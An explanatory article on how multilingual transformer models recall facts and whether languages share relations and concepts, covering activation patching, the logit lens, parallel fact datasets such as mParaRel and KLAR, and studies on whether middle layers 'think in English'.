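# How multilingual language models share relations and concepts across languages

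## What it would mean for languages to share a relation

A multilingual language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how texts in many languages continue. It completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "La capital de Francia es" with "París". Both sentences express the same relation, capital-of, but the model could produce these answers in two ways. It might use a single operation to map countries to their capitals in every language, so that the language matters only when the model processes the prompt and selects the output word. Or it might have learned capital-of separately from English and Spanish text, resulting in two operations that agree because both sets of texts describe the same world.

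Whether languages share a relation matters to anyone who wants to correct a model. If the model uses the same operation and the same stored facts for English and Spanish, a correction made in English should also appear in Spanish. Otherwise, someone has to repeat the correction in every language. A model could also share some stages of the process and duplicate others, so researchers need to ask about each stage separately.

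### How a model recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at a token position and leaves in place what was there before. The running total at each position is the residual stream:

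vector after layer n = vector after layer n−1 + attention update + feedforward update

The attention update brings in information from earlier positions in the text, using several attention heads in parallel. The feedforward update (also called the MLP update) works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Since only attention moves information between positions, any information about France that affects the word after "is" has to reach the position of "is" through attention.

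Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the model has to produce the object.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how two English-language models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), recall facts, and most later work on recall starts from its account. For each model, the researchers took about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, blocked attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens over a few neighbouring layers, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking the words that express the relation reduced the probability by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Blocking the subject reduced it by up to 60%, in the middle and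 upper layers. Based on these results and further interventions, they described recall as a process with three steps.

1. In the early layers, feedforward updates enrich the vector at the subject's last token with attributes. At "France" these might include Paris, French and Europe. When the researchers converted such vectors into their 50 most probable tokens, close to half were words that Wikipedia associates with the subject. Cancelling the early feedforward updates in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%.
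2. Information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use that information to extract the object from the enriched subject vector. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update at the last position already had the eventual answer as its top token.

Later work has supported some parts of this account more than others. The order of events has held up. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, tested four open models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters by activation patching, which means copying an internal vector from a run on one prompt into a run on another and observing how the output changes. Patching the last-token vector from a prompt about France's language into a prompt about France's capital made the models answer "French". This worked 10 to 16 layers earlier than swapping the country, where a vector from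 a prompt about Japan's capital made them answer "Tokyo".

Claims that factual recall happens in specific parts of a model have held up less well. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that in models based on Qwen the earliest attention layers contribute more to recall than the feedforward layers do. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "relation heads", which read the relation words and promote a whole class of answers, such as capitals in general, largely regardless of the subject. In this account, the model produces the right answer because several contributions add up. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports that when a prompt also names a year, two parallel routes carry the date's influence, and most prompts involve both.

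All of this concerns recall within one language. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, looked for the same three steps in multilingual models, using prompts in English and ten other languages. They concluded that the subject and the relation are largely independent of language by the time the model combines them, but that how the model extracts the object depends on the output language. So languages may share some of the steps in recalling a fact but not others.

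### The relation operator

To state the question exactly, let s be the subject's vector after enrichment, read at the last token of "France" or "Francia", and let o be the object's vector before the model has settled on a word. The relation operator R is whatever computation takes the one to the other, o = R(s). An output step D then turns o into a word. For the two prompts:

- English: "Paris" = D_en( R_en( s_en ) )
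- Spanish: "París" = D_es( R_es( s_es ) )

If the model has one capital-of operation, R_en and R_es are the same function and only the output steps differ. If it has two, R_en and R_es also differ, even where they give the same results. D_es stands for whatever the late layers do to turn an answer into a Spanish word, a stage called the language transition. It is not a separate component, because a model has one final vocabulary step for all its languages.

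In the simplest case, R is a linear relational map, o ≈ W s + b, with a matrix W and a fixed offset b for each relation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, 2023) looked for such maps for 47 relations. For 48% of the relations, they found a map that reproduced the model's answers for a majority of subjects.

The layer from which o is read matters more when comparing languages than within one language. Hernandez and colleagues read o from the last layer, where the vector already points to a particular token. For the capital of the United Kingdom, that is the first token of "London" in English and of "Londres" in Spanish. An operator that runs to the last layer must therefore differ between the two languages, even in a model with a single capital-of operation, because it includes the transition into the output language. A fair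 comparison has to read o from an earlier layer or first remove the effect of the output language.

### Five claims that often run together

Statements that languages "share" something inside a model can mean any of these:

1. Shared subspace: the vectors of both languages vary along the same directions.
2. Matching vectors: words with the same meaning, such as "France" and "Francia", have nearly the same vector, apart from a constant difference between the languages.
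3. Shared operator: the same R takes the country to its capital in both languages.
4. Shared fact: both prompts draw on one stored association between France and Paris, and the weights do not hold a copy for each language.
5. Same answer: the model names the same city in both languages.

Each can be true while the next is false.

Two languages can share a subspace without placing matching words at the same points in it. If the vectors for capital cities all lay on a flat sheet within the model's much larger space, English and Spanish could use the same sheet but arrange the cities on it differently, with "París" where English has "Rome". Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, compared 88 languages in the model XLM-R after subtracting each language's average vector. In layers six to eleven, the remaining subspaces differed on average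 by no more than a rotation of under five degrees would produce. This comparison doesn't show where individual words lie within the subspaces. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) described a toy model whose two languages had almost the same subspace (overlap 0.944) but unrelated vectors for matching numbers (cosine similarity 0.015). Cross-probing, which *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) applies to artificial languages, is a stricter test in which a linear classifier is trained on vectors from one language and tested on the other. The classifier succeeds only if the two languages encode the same information in the same coordinates.

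Even if "France" and "Francia" have the same vector, and "Paris" and "París" do too, a model can still use different computations to get from the country to its capital in each language. The words "capital de" might activate one group of attention heads and "capital of" another.

"The same operator" can mean the same function from inputs to outputs or, more strictly, the same parts of the network computing that function. Even staying within one language does not guarantee the stricter kind of sameness. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched two 8-billion-parameter models for minimal sets of layers that suffice to work out an attribute of a subject. For most facts, they found at least one alternative set that also sufficed. If a model can retrieve a fact through several sets of layers in English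 alone, its use of a different set for a Spanish prompt is weak evidence for a separate Spanish relation.

Languages can also share an operator but store the facts it reads separately. In the three-step account, the model adds the attribute to the subject's vector during enrichment, before it uses the relation to pick the attribute out. Some weights might add Amsterdam to the vector for "the Netherlands" and others might add it to the vector for "Países Bajos", and one operator could then read the capital from either vector. In that case, changing the English store would not change the Spanish answer. If the Spanish store lacked the fact, the model would fail in Spanish even though its capital-of operator was intact.

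Finally, the model can retrieve the right fact and still output the wrong word. Given a Spanish prompt, it may retrieve London but fail at the transition to Spanish, and output the English word or a different city. Relation heads could also cause an error if the Spanish phrasing promotes capitals in general more strongly than the English phrasing does, because a famous capital could then outweigh the correct one.

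Matching answers in two languages do not show that the languages share a relation. Two models trained separately, one on English and one on Spanish, would both name Paris while sharing nothing. Different scores are just as hard to interpret. Fierro and colleagues found that the model EuroLLM gave the correct object for 2,332 facts in English, 1,913 in Spanish, 308 in Korean and 42 in Japanese. Part of that drop probably comes from the prompts. For this type of model, the researchers could use only sentence templates that end with the object, and Japanese and Korean sentences normally end with the verb. They used all the templates with mT5, which can fill a gap anywhere in a sentence, and the drop from English to Japanese was much smaller, from 1,543 to 358.

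Different tests therefore address different claims. The logit lens test in the table applies the model's final output step to a middle-layer vector, which gives a ranking of tokens. The function vector test uses a vector that makes the model carry out a task, such as naming the capital, on whatever input it is given.

| Test | Claim it bears on | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
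| Comparing the directions along which two languages vary | Shared subspace | Whether words with the same meaning have the same place |
| Comparing the vectors of translations; cross-probing | Matching vectors | Whether the model uses the match when it answers |
| Logit lens on the middle layers | Matching vectors, indirectly | Whether an English token there stands for English or for a concept |
| Patching a concept from one language into another | Matching vectors, as the model uses them | Which operation then acts on the concept |
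| Patching a relation from one language into another | Shared operator | Whether the same parts compute it in both languages |
| Fitting a linear relational map or function vector in one language and using it in another | Shared operator, as a function | Whether the same parts compute it in both languages |
| Switching off neurons found in one language | Shared operator, as parts of the network; sometimes shared fact | Whether the neurons serve this relation or something more general |
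| Editing a fact through one language and asking in another (edit transfer) | Shared fact | Whether the edit changed the stored fact or a later stage of recall |
| Comparing answers across languages (cross-lingual consistency) | Same answer | How the model reached them |

### Additive and entangled representations

Behind several of these tests stands a simple model of how meaning and language combine in a vector. In the additive model, the vector x for a concept c in language L is the sum of a meaning part and a language part:

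x(c, L) = m(c) + g(L)

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) use the capital-of relation to show how a vector could combine a meaning part and a language part. The vector for "capital of Canada" would be an Ottawa part plus an English part, and the vector for the Dutch "hoofdstad van Canada" would be the same Ottawa part plus a Dutch part. In the version in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, by Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), the two parts also lie in subspaces at right angles to each other, so either can change without affecting the other. The meaning parts would make up a concept space, a set of middle-layer representations in which the model treats words with the same meaning alike.

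The alternative is the entangled model, which does not represent language and concept separately, so changing the language changes how the model represents the concept. To translate, an entangled model needs a procedure for each pair of input and output languages, as Dumas and colleagues point out, whereas a model with separate representations needs only one output procedure per language. For ten languages, that means 90 procedures instead of 10.

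Averaging a concept's vectors across several languages distinguishes the two models more directly. Under the additive model, averaging leaves the meaning part unchanged and mixes only the language parts. Under the entangled model, the mean mixes language-specific concepts and should be hard to use. Dumas and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B translated words better from the mean than from a single language's vector, which favours the additive model. However, they tested only simple concepts and left open whether subtler entanglement exists.

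Schut and colleagues mixed two languages' vectors for the same capital in varying proportions, and accuracy stayed between the two languages' own accuracies. This is weaker evidence for a shared representation than it looks. If each vector separately leads the model to Ottawa, a mixture could too, even if the vectors have no Ottawa component in common.

Some findings that seem to count against the additive model do not. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, could recover the language of a sentence from every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, including the middle layers that others had described as language-neutral. But the additive model has a language part in every vector, so it predicts exactly that. What would count against it is a remainder that depends on the particular combination of concept and language:

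x(c, L) = m(c) + g(L) + e(c, L)

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) measured these terms in the encoder of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model, using 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. For words presented alone, the concept accounted for 44.7% of the variance and the language for 25.7%, leaving a remainder of about 30%. When the words were placed in a fixed English sentence, the shares were 64.4% and 3.8%, leaving about 32%. The additive model therefore describes most of the variation, but far from all of it. The remainder is an upper limit on entanglement because it also includes the effects of poor translations, words that split into many tokens, and other accidents. A translation encoder is also a favorable test case, because its training rewards representing different languages similarly.

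*Double Trouble* (2026) raises a different complication by comparing models that learned English alongside different second languages. The same English concept, such as "wedding dress", can shift towards opposite ends of a semantic contrast depending on the second language, and on average the differences are largest in the middle layers. The additive formula could still hold within any one of these models, but both languages would have shaped the meaning part, so it would be shared without being neutral between them.

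For relations, the choice between the two models has a consequence that one can work out. Suppose capital-of is a linear relational map shared by English and Spanish, and subject vectors are additive. Then

R(s_es) − R(s_en) = W( g(es) − g(en) )

The meaning part cancels, so the difference between the two object vectors is the same for every country, and one fixed correction would adapt the English map to Spanish. If the subject vectors are entangled, the difference varies by country, and a map fitted in English could fail on Spanish subjects even though the model applies a single operator to both.

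## Choosing facts, languages and prompts

A test for a shared relation needs the same facts in several languages, and a prompt in each language that the model can complete with the object of the fact. The choice of facts limits what the test can show. For instance, if the English and Spanish answers have the same spelling, researchers cannot tell from the output which language the model was answering in.

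### Parallel sets of facts

Most of the available sets draw directly or indirectly on Wikidata, a free database that stores facts as triples and lists names for people, places and things in many languages.

mParaRel is the translated version of ParaRel, an English set that *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) introduced. ParaRel covers 38 relations and has on average 8.63 sentence patterns for each, such as "[X] died in [Y]". For mParaRel, which *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes, researchers ran these patterns through five machine translation systems and added patterns from an older multilingual set. Reviewers then checked a random half of the patterns in their language. The result covers 45 languages, and its many paraphrases let researchers see whether a finding depends on the wording. But a fact drops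 out of a language if Wikidata has no name there for its subject or object, so the languages don't all contain the same facts. Fierro and colleagues therefore kept only triples present in all their languages. For the two models that need the object at the end of the sentence, they had to lift this restriction for Turkish, Korean, Japanese and Persian, where too few examples would have remained. They also removed prompts that give the answer away, such as "Microsoft Outlook is developed by".

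KLAR avoids the word-order problem by turning every prompt into a question followed by "The answer is:", so the object comes last even in Japanese and Korean. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, built it from an earlier set in which the object often stood in the middle of the sentence. KLAR has 2,619 facts in 17 languages and 20 relations. GPT-3.5 wrote and translated the templates. The researchers reviewed the Chinese, Spanish and Japanese versions by hand and relied on back-translation for the rest. There are 602 facts about official languages and 336 about capitals, but only 35 about birthplaces, so official languages make up 23% of an average over all facts.

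*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,862 triples, but these cover only 477 distinct facts, each in six languages. The facts span ten relations, including currencies and musicians' instruments but not capitals. OpenAI's model o1 proposed the facts and wrote the prompts, and the researchers checked both by hand, but the sample prompts in the paper still contain errors. The French prompt about Brazil's currency has the Spanish spelling "Brasil", and the Spanish one has the French "Brésil". A Spanish prompt that should ask which language the *Iliad* was written in has the answer, "griego" (Greek), in place of the title. The French prompt about Canada's official language ends in "l'", which can precede "anglais" but not "français", although both are official languages there.

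*PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) has by far the largest set, with 58,807 facts across 14 relations and 12 languages, all as multiple-choice questions. The researchers made it mainly to train models to answer consistently. They started with 100,113 candidate facts and discarded about 41%. Capital-of is missing here too, because too few of its facts had names in enough of the languages.

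Their checks suggest how many errors an unchecked set may contain. Among 7,708 answer names that looked risky, 275 were wrong, often because a proper name had been translated as an ordinary word. In 784 Arabic questions about citizenship, the word for "country" had been translated as "municipality". The wrong options were a more serious problem, because a rule that ignored the question and picked whichever option was most often the right answer elsewhere scored 69.97%, compared with 25% for guessing. Such a rule picks the same option in every language, so a model that had learned it would look consistent across languages without recalling anything. When the researchers drew new wrong options from the pool of right answers, the rule's score fell to 29.15%.

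A multiple-choice prompt already contains the object, so the model can select it without producing it from the subject. This is a drawback when studying recall, and better answer options cannot remove it.

### Word lists for single concepts

Tests that move a single concept, such as BOOK, from one language to another need words rather than facts. The main difficulty is deciding which words count as correct. Dumas and colleagues took synonyms from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary network, so "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" all count as French for SHOP. They drew their concepts from 200 picturable words in a list of Basic English.

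In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) extracted 2,147 concepts from Multi-SimLex, a set of words that human translators had put into 13 languages. They tried adding synonyms from BabelNet, but these were too loose for this broader vocabulary; those for "acid", for example, included street names for LSD. They therefore left synonyms out and chose 256 pairs of nouns whose translations had no word in common in any of the languages.

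Accepting only one translation causes the opposite error. The set gives "wife" for the French "femme", so automatic scoring marks "woman" as wrong. Words spelled the same in two languages also cause trouble. For example, the model copied the French "coin" (corner) into English as "coin". Körner and colleagues had native speakers sort the outputs by hand to separate such cases from real failures.

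### What makes a fact usable

The relation should allow only one correct object per subject. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) measures consistency only on the ParaRel relations that meet this condition. A country usually borders several others, so a model asked for a neighbour of Spain could answer France in English and Portugal in Spanish and be right both times. Relations that seem to have one answer can still be ambiguous. In the audit by von Rad and colleagues, the judge (GPT-4o with web search) marked 25% of birthplace questions and 20% of continent questions as ambiguous, in some cases because people shared a name.

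If the test has to show which language the model is answering in, the object also needs a different spelling in each language. "Asia", for example, is the same in English and Spanish. Fierro and colleagues had to exclude such cases when they copied vectors from English prompts into prompts in other languages. With the model EuroLLM, they could distinguish the English form of the target prompt's answer from the other language's form in 755 of 880 English–Spanish prompt pairs, 827 of 846 English–Russian pairs, and all 991 English–Korean pairs. The loss is greatest between languages that share a script and many names, where one would also most expect the model to share relations and concepts.

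Many studies score only the first token the model produces, so they can't distinguish answers that are spelled differently but start with the same token. Wang and colleagues report that the multilingual model BLOOM, asked in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, answered 南美洲 (South America) instead of 南极洲 (Antarctica). Both begin with the token 南 ("south"), so a first-token score would count the answer as correct. Questions about capitals have the same problem, because the Chinese names for Brussels, Budapest, Bucharest and Prague all begin with 布.

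Wang and colleagues and Körner and colleagues solve this for outputs by scoring the whole answer. That does not work with the logit lens, which reads one token at a time from a middle layer, so there the answers must have no starting token in common. Dumas and colleagues add up the probabilities of every token that could begin any accepted word, including fragments such as "Kat" for "Katze", and reject a pair of concepts if any of these sets of tokens overlap. Lu and colleagues are much less strict when they read English answers from the middle layers. They accept any token that appears anywhere inside the correct answer, which, taken literally, would include a single letter.

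When researchers compare the vectors of two languages at the last token, prompts that end in the same token can make the vectors more similar. In KLAR, every prompt ends in a colon. Llama 2 usually treats the colon as a separate token, and Wang and colleagues found that this makes the vectors of different languages similar in the earliest layers, before the model has processed the fact. Chinese and Japanese prompts use a different colon and don't show the effect. BLOOM often merges the colon with the word before it, so its early similarities are lower. Researchers can correct for the effect by also measuring the similarity between prompts about unrelated facts, which end in the same colon, and interpreting only the difference between the two similarities.

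### Keeping only the facts a model gets right

Studies of how a model recalls facts usually discard the prompts it answers wrongly. Fierro and colleagues tried every suitable phrasing of each fact and kept the fact if at least one phrasing produced the exact object. For XGLM, a multilingual model with 7.5 billion parameters, this left very different numbers:

| Language | Facts tried | Facts kept |
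|---|---|---|
| English | 4,147 | 1,812 |
| Spanish | 4,167 | 1,380 |
| Japanese | 1,790 | 6 |
| Persian | 4,388 | 7 |

Persian is not one of XGLM's 30 training languages, so the model's failure in Persian is unsurprising. XGLM was trained on Japanese, but few Japanese templates end with the object. The researchers left both languages out of their analysis of XGLM, along with Korean and Hebrew.

Results from the remaining facts describe sharing where recall works, so they can make a model look more unified than it is. Suppose a model has one reliable way of finding capitals, but Spanish prompts trigger it only half the time and fail otherwise. The filter removes the failures, so every remaining Spanish prompt uses the same operation as English, and a study of those prompts would find complete sharing. The filter can also remove most of the data. Lu and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 3B answered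 only 21.3% of their non-English prompts correctly. They and Wang and colleagues therefore examined wrong answers as well.

Trying several phrasings adds a smaller bias. The model gets more chances to succeed in a language with more templates, and the phrasing that works in Spanish may not be a translation of the one that works in English.

### A worked example: capital-of in English, Spanish and Chinese

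KLAR's 336 capital facts are an obvious starting point, but some are unsuitable. Wang and colleagues show errors on West Germany, Vichy France and the Byzantine Empire. These states no longer exist, and the capitals of the last two are debatable. Their Spanish prompt about the Kingdom of the Netherlands has "de Reino" where grammar requires "del Reino". It also asks where the capital is located, so "in Europe" would be a correct answer.

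It is safer to use present-day countries whose Spanish names take no article, and a plain statement as the prompt:

- English: "The capital of Poland is"
- Spanish: "La capital de Polonia es"
- Chinese: "波兰的首都是"

All three put the object last and end in different words, which avoids the shared colon. Each country must then pass the checks on its answers.

| Country | English | Spanish | Chinese | Decision |
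|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Warsaw | Varsovia | 华沙 | Keep, but score the whole answer: Washington (华盛顿) starts with the same character |
| Sweden | Stockholm | Estocolmo | 斯德哥尔摩 | Keep |
| Armenia | Yerevan | Ereván | 埃里温 | Keep |
| Spain | Madrid | Madrid | 马德里 | Reject: same word in English and Spanish |
| France | Paris | París | 巴黎 | Reject: both Latin spellings can start with the token "Par" |
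| China | Beijing | Pekín | 北京 | Reject: Spanish texts also use "Beijing" |
| Egypt | Cairo | El Cairo | 开罗 | Reject: "El" does not identify the city, and the rest matches the English |
| Mexico | Mexico City | Ciudad de México | 墨西哥城 | Reject: the answer contains the subject |
| Georgia | Tbilisi | Tiflis | 第比利斯 | Reject: in English and Spanish, "Georgia" is also a US state; the Chinese name means only the country |
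| Bolivia | Sucre | Sucre | 苏克雷 | Reject: the government sits in La Paz, so two answers are defensible |

Few capitals have names that differ as much between English and Spanish as Warsaw and Varsovia, so a set that follows these rules will be small. Some rules can be relaxed for certain tests. For example, France and Spain work for comparing English with Chinese, and they can be used in all three languages if the test only measures whether the model names the right city.

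Activation patching also needs pairs of countries. Poland and Sweden work well together because their six answers all start differently. Patching a relation requires a second relation for the same countries. KLAR has many examples for official language, but Chinese forms many language names from the name of the country. Polish is 波兰语, which is Poland (波兰) plus a character for "language", so a model could get most of that answer by copying the subject.

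The last step is to run the model on every item in each language before filtering. For each pair of languages, the researcher should count the facts the model gets right in both, in only one, and in neither. Those it gets right in both can be used in the patching experiments, and those it gets right in only one are needed to find out where recall fails.

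## Reading what the middle layers represent

A researcher can run the model on suitable prompts and save the residual stream after every layer without changing the computation. The saved vectors mean little on their own, so researchers either convert a vector into words or measure how similar the vectors from two prompts are.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, converts a vector into words. Vectors have the same length in every layer, so one can apply the model's final output step to any of them. For the Spanish prompt about Poland, the procedure is:

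1. Run the model on "La capital de Polonia es" and save the vector h at the last token after a chosen layer.
2. Normalise h in the way the model normalises its final vector.
3. Multiply h by the unembedding matrix, which has one row u(t) for each token t in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, its logit: z(t) = u(t) · h.
4. Convert the scores into probabilities: p(t) = exp z(t) / Σ exp z(j), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.
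5. Note the probabilities of "Varsovia" and "Warsaw", or of their first tokens, and repeat for the next layer.

If "Warsaw" has the higher probability after layer 20 and "Varsovia" after layer 32, the vector first pointed more towards the English token and later more towards the Spanish one.

The readings are least reliable in the early layers because training fits the output step only to vectors from the last layer, and earlier vectors may be arranged differently. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose a script, therefore applies the lens only to the last ten layers. It treats the results as a sign of what one can decode from a vector, not as direct evidence of what causes the output.

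### English before Chinese in Llama 2

Much of the debate about the language of the middle layers goes back to Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. They studied Meta's Llama 2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt, which contained no English, listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then gave a fifth French word, "fleur", for the model to translate as 花 (flower). The researchers also had the model repeat Chinese words and fill gaps in Chinese definitions. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read both probabilities directly from the lens.

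In the translation and gap-filling tasks, all three sizes of Llama 2 showed the same pattern. Neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply and then declined, and the Chinese word overtook it and spiked in the last five layers. For translation into Chinese, the largest model, with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, went through three phases:

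| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | More probable word | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15 | Neither | About 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | About 20% |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese | Rising to 30% |

Token energy measures how closely a vector aligns with the vectors of the output tokens, relative to how closely those token vectors align with each other. The low values in the middle layers mean most of the vector lies in directions that hardly affect the token scores. Those directions could hold the context or the language the prompt asks for, but the lens does not show this information because it can only return words from the vocabulary.

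Wendler and colleagues interpret the middle layers of Llama 2 as representing concepts. In their view, the vector for a concept lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one because the model was trained on so much English. English would then serve as a pivot for meaning, but the model would not translate "fleur" into the word "flower" as an intermediate step.

The model's vocabulary may explain part of the English lead. When the model only had to repeat a word, the Chinese word's probability rose together with that of its English equivalent, whereas in German, French and Russian the English word's probability rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. If a Russian word is split into several tokens, no single Russian token represents the concept, which may be why the English word's probability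 rises first.

### English, other training languages or none

Researchers have since disagreed about whether models "think in English". The three main positions are that the middle layers work in English, in whichever languages dominated training, or in no language. Schut and colleagues make the strongest case for English. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked, for each word, whether its English equivalent appeared in the lens readings. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of the words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama and Aya, words such as prepositions and articles seldom did.

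We can't tell from these percentages whether the model thinks in English or has concepts that lie close to English words, because the English word would appear in the readings either way. Schut and colleagues also pushed the model's output towards a topic by adding steering vectors to the residual stream. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors computed from the language the model was writing in. The researchers argue that in a universal space, vectors from all languages should work about equally well. But the model may represent English words more precisely because it has seen them more often, in which case English vectors would work better even in a universal space.

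Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, steered Llama 3 towards positive or negative sentiment on 1,000 openings of Spanish texts and 1,000 of Chinese texts. The difference between the vectors for the English words "Good" and "Bad" worked about as well as the Spanish or Chinese equivalent. They hypothesize that a model maps inputs with the same meaning to nearby points in one shared space, whatever the language, and that words from the dominant training language lie close to those points. If so, a model trained mainly on a language other than English should show that language in its middle layers.

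Several experiments support this prediction. When Wu and colleagues gave English text to Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, Chinese was more prominent in the middle layers, and English became more prominent only at the end. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 with two Japanese models of the same size. Swallow is Llama 2 trained further on text that was 90% Japanese, while LLM-jp was trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese. On Japanese prompts, the middle layers of Llama 2 showed English, those of Swallow showed both languages, and those of LLM-jp showed almost only Japanese when it repeated words or filled in missing words. In LLM-jp's middle layers, English was more probable than Japanese when the model had to produce French, but Japanese was more probable when it had to produce Chinese.

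Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the dominant language affects the content of an answer. They asked in Japanese which month the new school term starts in Japan. The middle layers of Llama 2 favoured nine, for September, which is when American schools start. The correct answer, April, appeared only in later layers. If the middle layers had held the correct answer in English, the lens should have shown "April" or "four". The error did not occur in LLM-jp. This example is one prompt from a small set, but it suggests that the dominant language can affect which facts the middle layers represent.

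The evidence is less clear for models trained on a more balanced mix of languages. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, applied the lens to 54 word-translation tasks. When the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya-23 translated from English into Chinese, several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the input nor the output language. English still had the highest probability. The comparison model Llama 3.1 showed mostly English, and a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese showed mostly Chinese. Because Japanese and Chinese share many characters, some of the apparent Japanese could be Chinese. The prompts in this example also contained English words, so the English readings are weaker evidence of a pivot than those of Wendler and colleagues, whose prompts contained none.

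The best support for the view that the middle layers don't work in any language comes from BLOOM, whose training data is only 31.3% English. Wu and colleagues found no dominant language in its middle layers, where the closest tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. Wang and colleagues tested a much smaller version of BLOOM, with 560 million parameters, on recall prompts from KLAR. They found a mixture of mainly European languages, which stayed similar across prompt languages in both BLOOM and Llama 2. They concluded that a model has its own concept space, which need not match any human language.

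Researchers have not reached a consensus, as *Shared Doubt* (2026) notes in reviewing this work, and one reason is that the answer depends on the method. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same vectors, across up to 12 models and 27 languages:

- The plain logit lens gave much more probability to English than the other two methods did.
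- The tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer before the output step, favoured the languages of the task. Its training makes each layer's reading resemble the final prediction, so it can hide an intermediate English stage. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it for this reason.
- A clustering method modelled the region that each language's vectors occupy and estimated which region a new vector belonged to. It also gave less probability to English and more to the languages of the task, although it may respond to script or topic as well as to language.

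A vector can therefore lie among the French vectors and still yield an English word. The results of the plain lens and the clustering method differed most for moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. The most multilingual models, such as Apertus, showed little English with either method.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, offer a further explanation for the English words that appear in the middle layers. They copied last-token vectors between translation prompts in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. A vector from a prompt that asked for English switched the output to English from about layers 15 and 16, even if it came from an unrelated sentence. The content of the sentence carried over only from layer 17, and the choice of a particular non-English language was settled around layer 24. So an English word in the middle layers may reflect both a concept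 and a default towards English that is unrelated to it.

These studies show that English is not a necessary intermediate language, because training on other languages changes what the lens shows. They do not show whether an English word in the lens output represents the word itself or a concept near it. This distinction matters less for shared relations. If both "The capital of Poland is" and "La capital de Polonia es" lead to a vector close to "Warsaw", the two languages share that stage, whether or not we call the vector English. Researchers can find out how far they share it by comparing the vectors without converting them into words.

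### Comparing vectors across languages

The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two vectors a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. Unlike the lens, this measure includes every direction, even those that don't affect the output scores. To compare English and Spanish, a researcher saves the last-token vectors of matching prompts at the same layer, calculates their similarity, averages over many facts and repeats this for every layer.

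Because a shared colon, for instance, can also raise the average, the comparison needs a baseline. Wu and colleagues asked whether an English sentence is more similar to its Chinese translation than to an unrelated Chinese sentence:

cos(English, translation) > cos(English, unrelated Chinese)

They measured the similarity of 5,260 professionally translated sentence pairs at each layer and subtracted the average similarity of non-matching pairs. In Llama 2, Llama 3, Baichuan-2 and BLOOM, translations were more similar than non-matching pairs, most clearly in the middle layers. BLOOM is the most informative case because it shows that a model can have similar vectors for translations even in middle layers where the lens had returned mostly meaningless symbols.

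Two studies from 2026 complicate the idea of language-neutral middle layers. Martins and Dunn could recover the language of a sentence from every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. They used 400,000 sentences from European Parliament proceedings, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French. They averaged each sentence's token vectors and compared the result with the average for each language. In layers 1, 8 and 16, 98% to 99% of the sentences were closest to their own language's average. A classifier for about 200 languages scored between 0.88 and 0.91 out of 1 at every layer, and it did no worse on the middle layers than on the last one.

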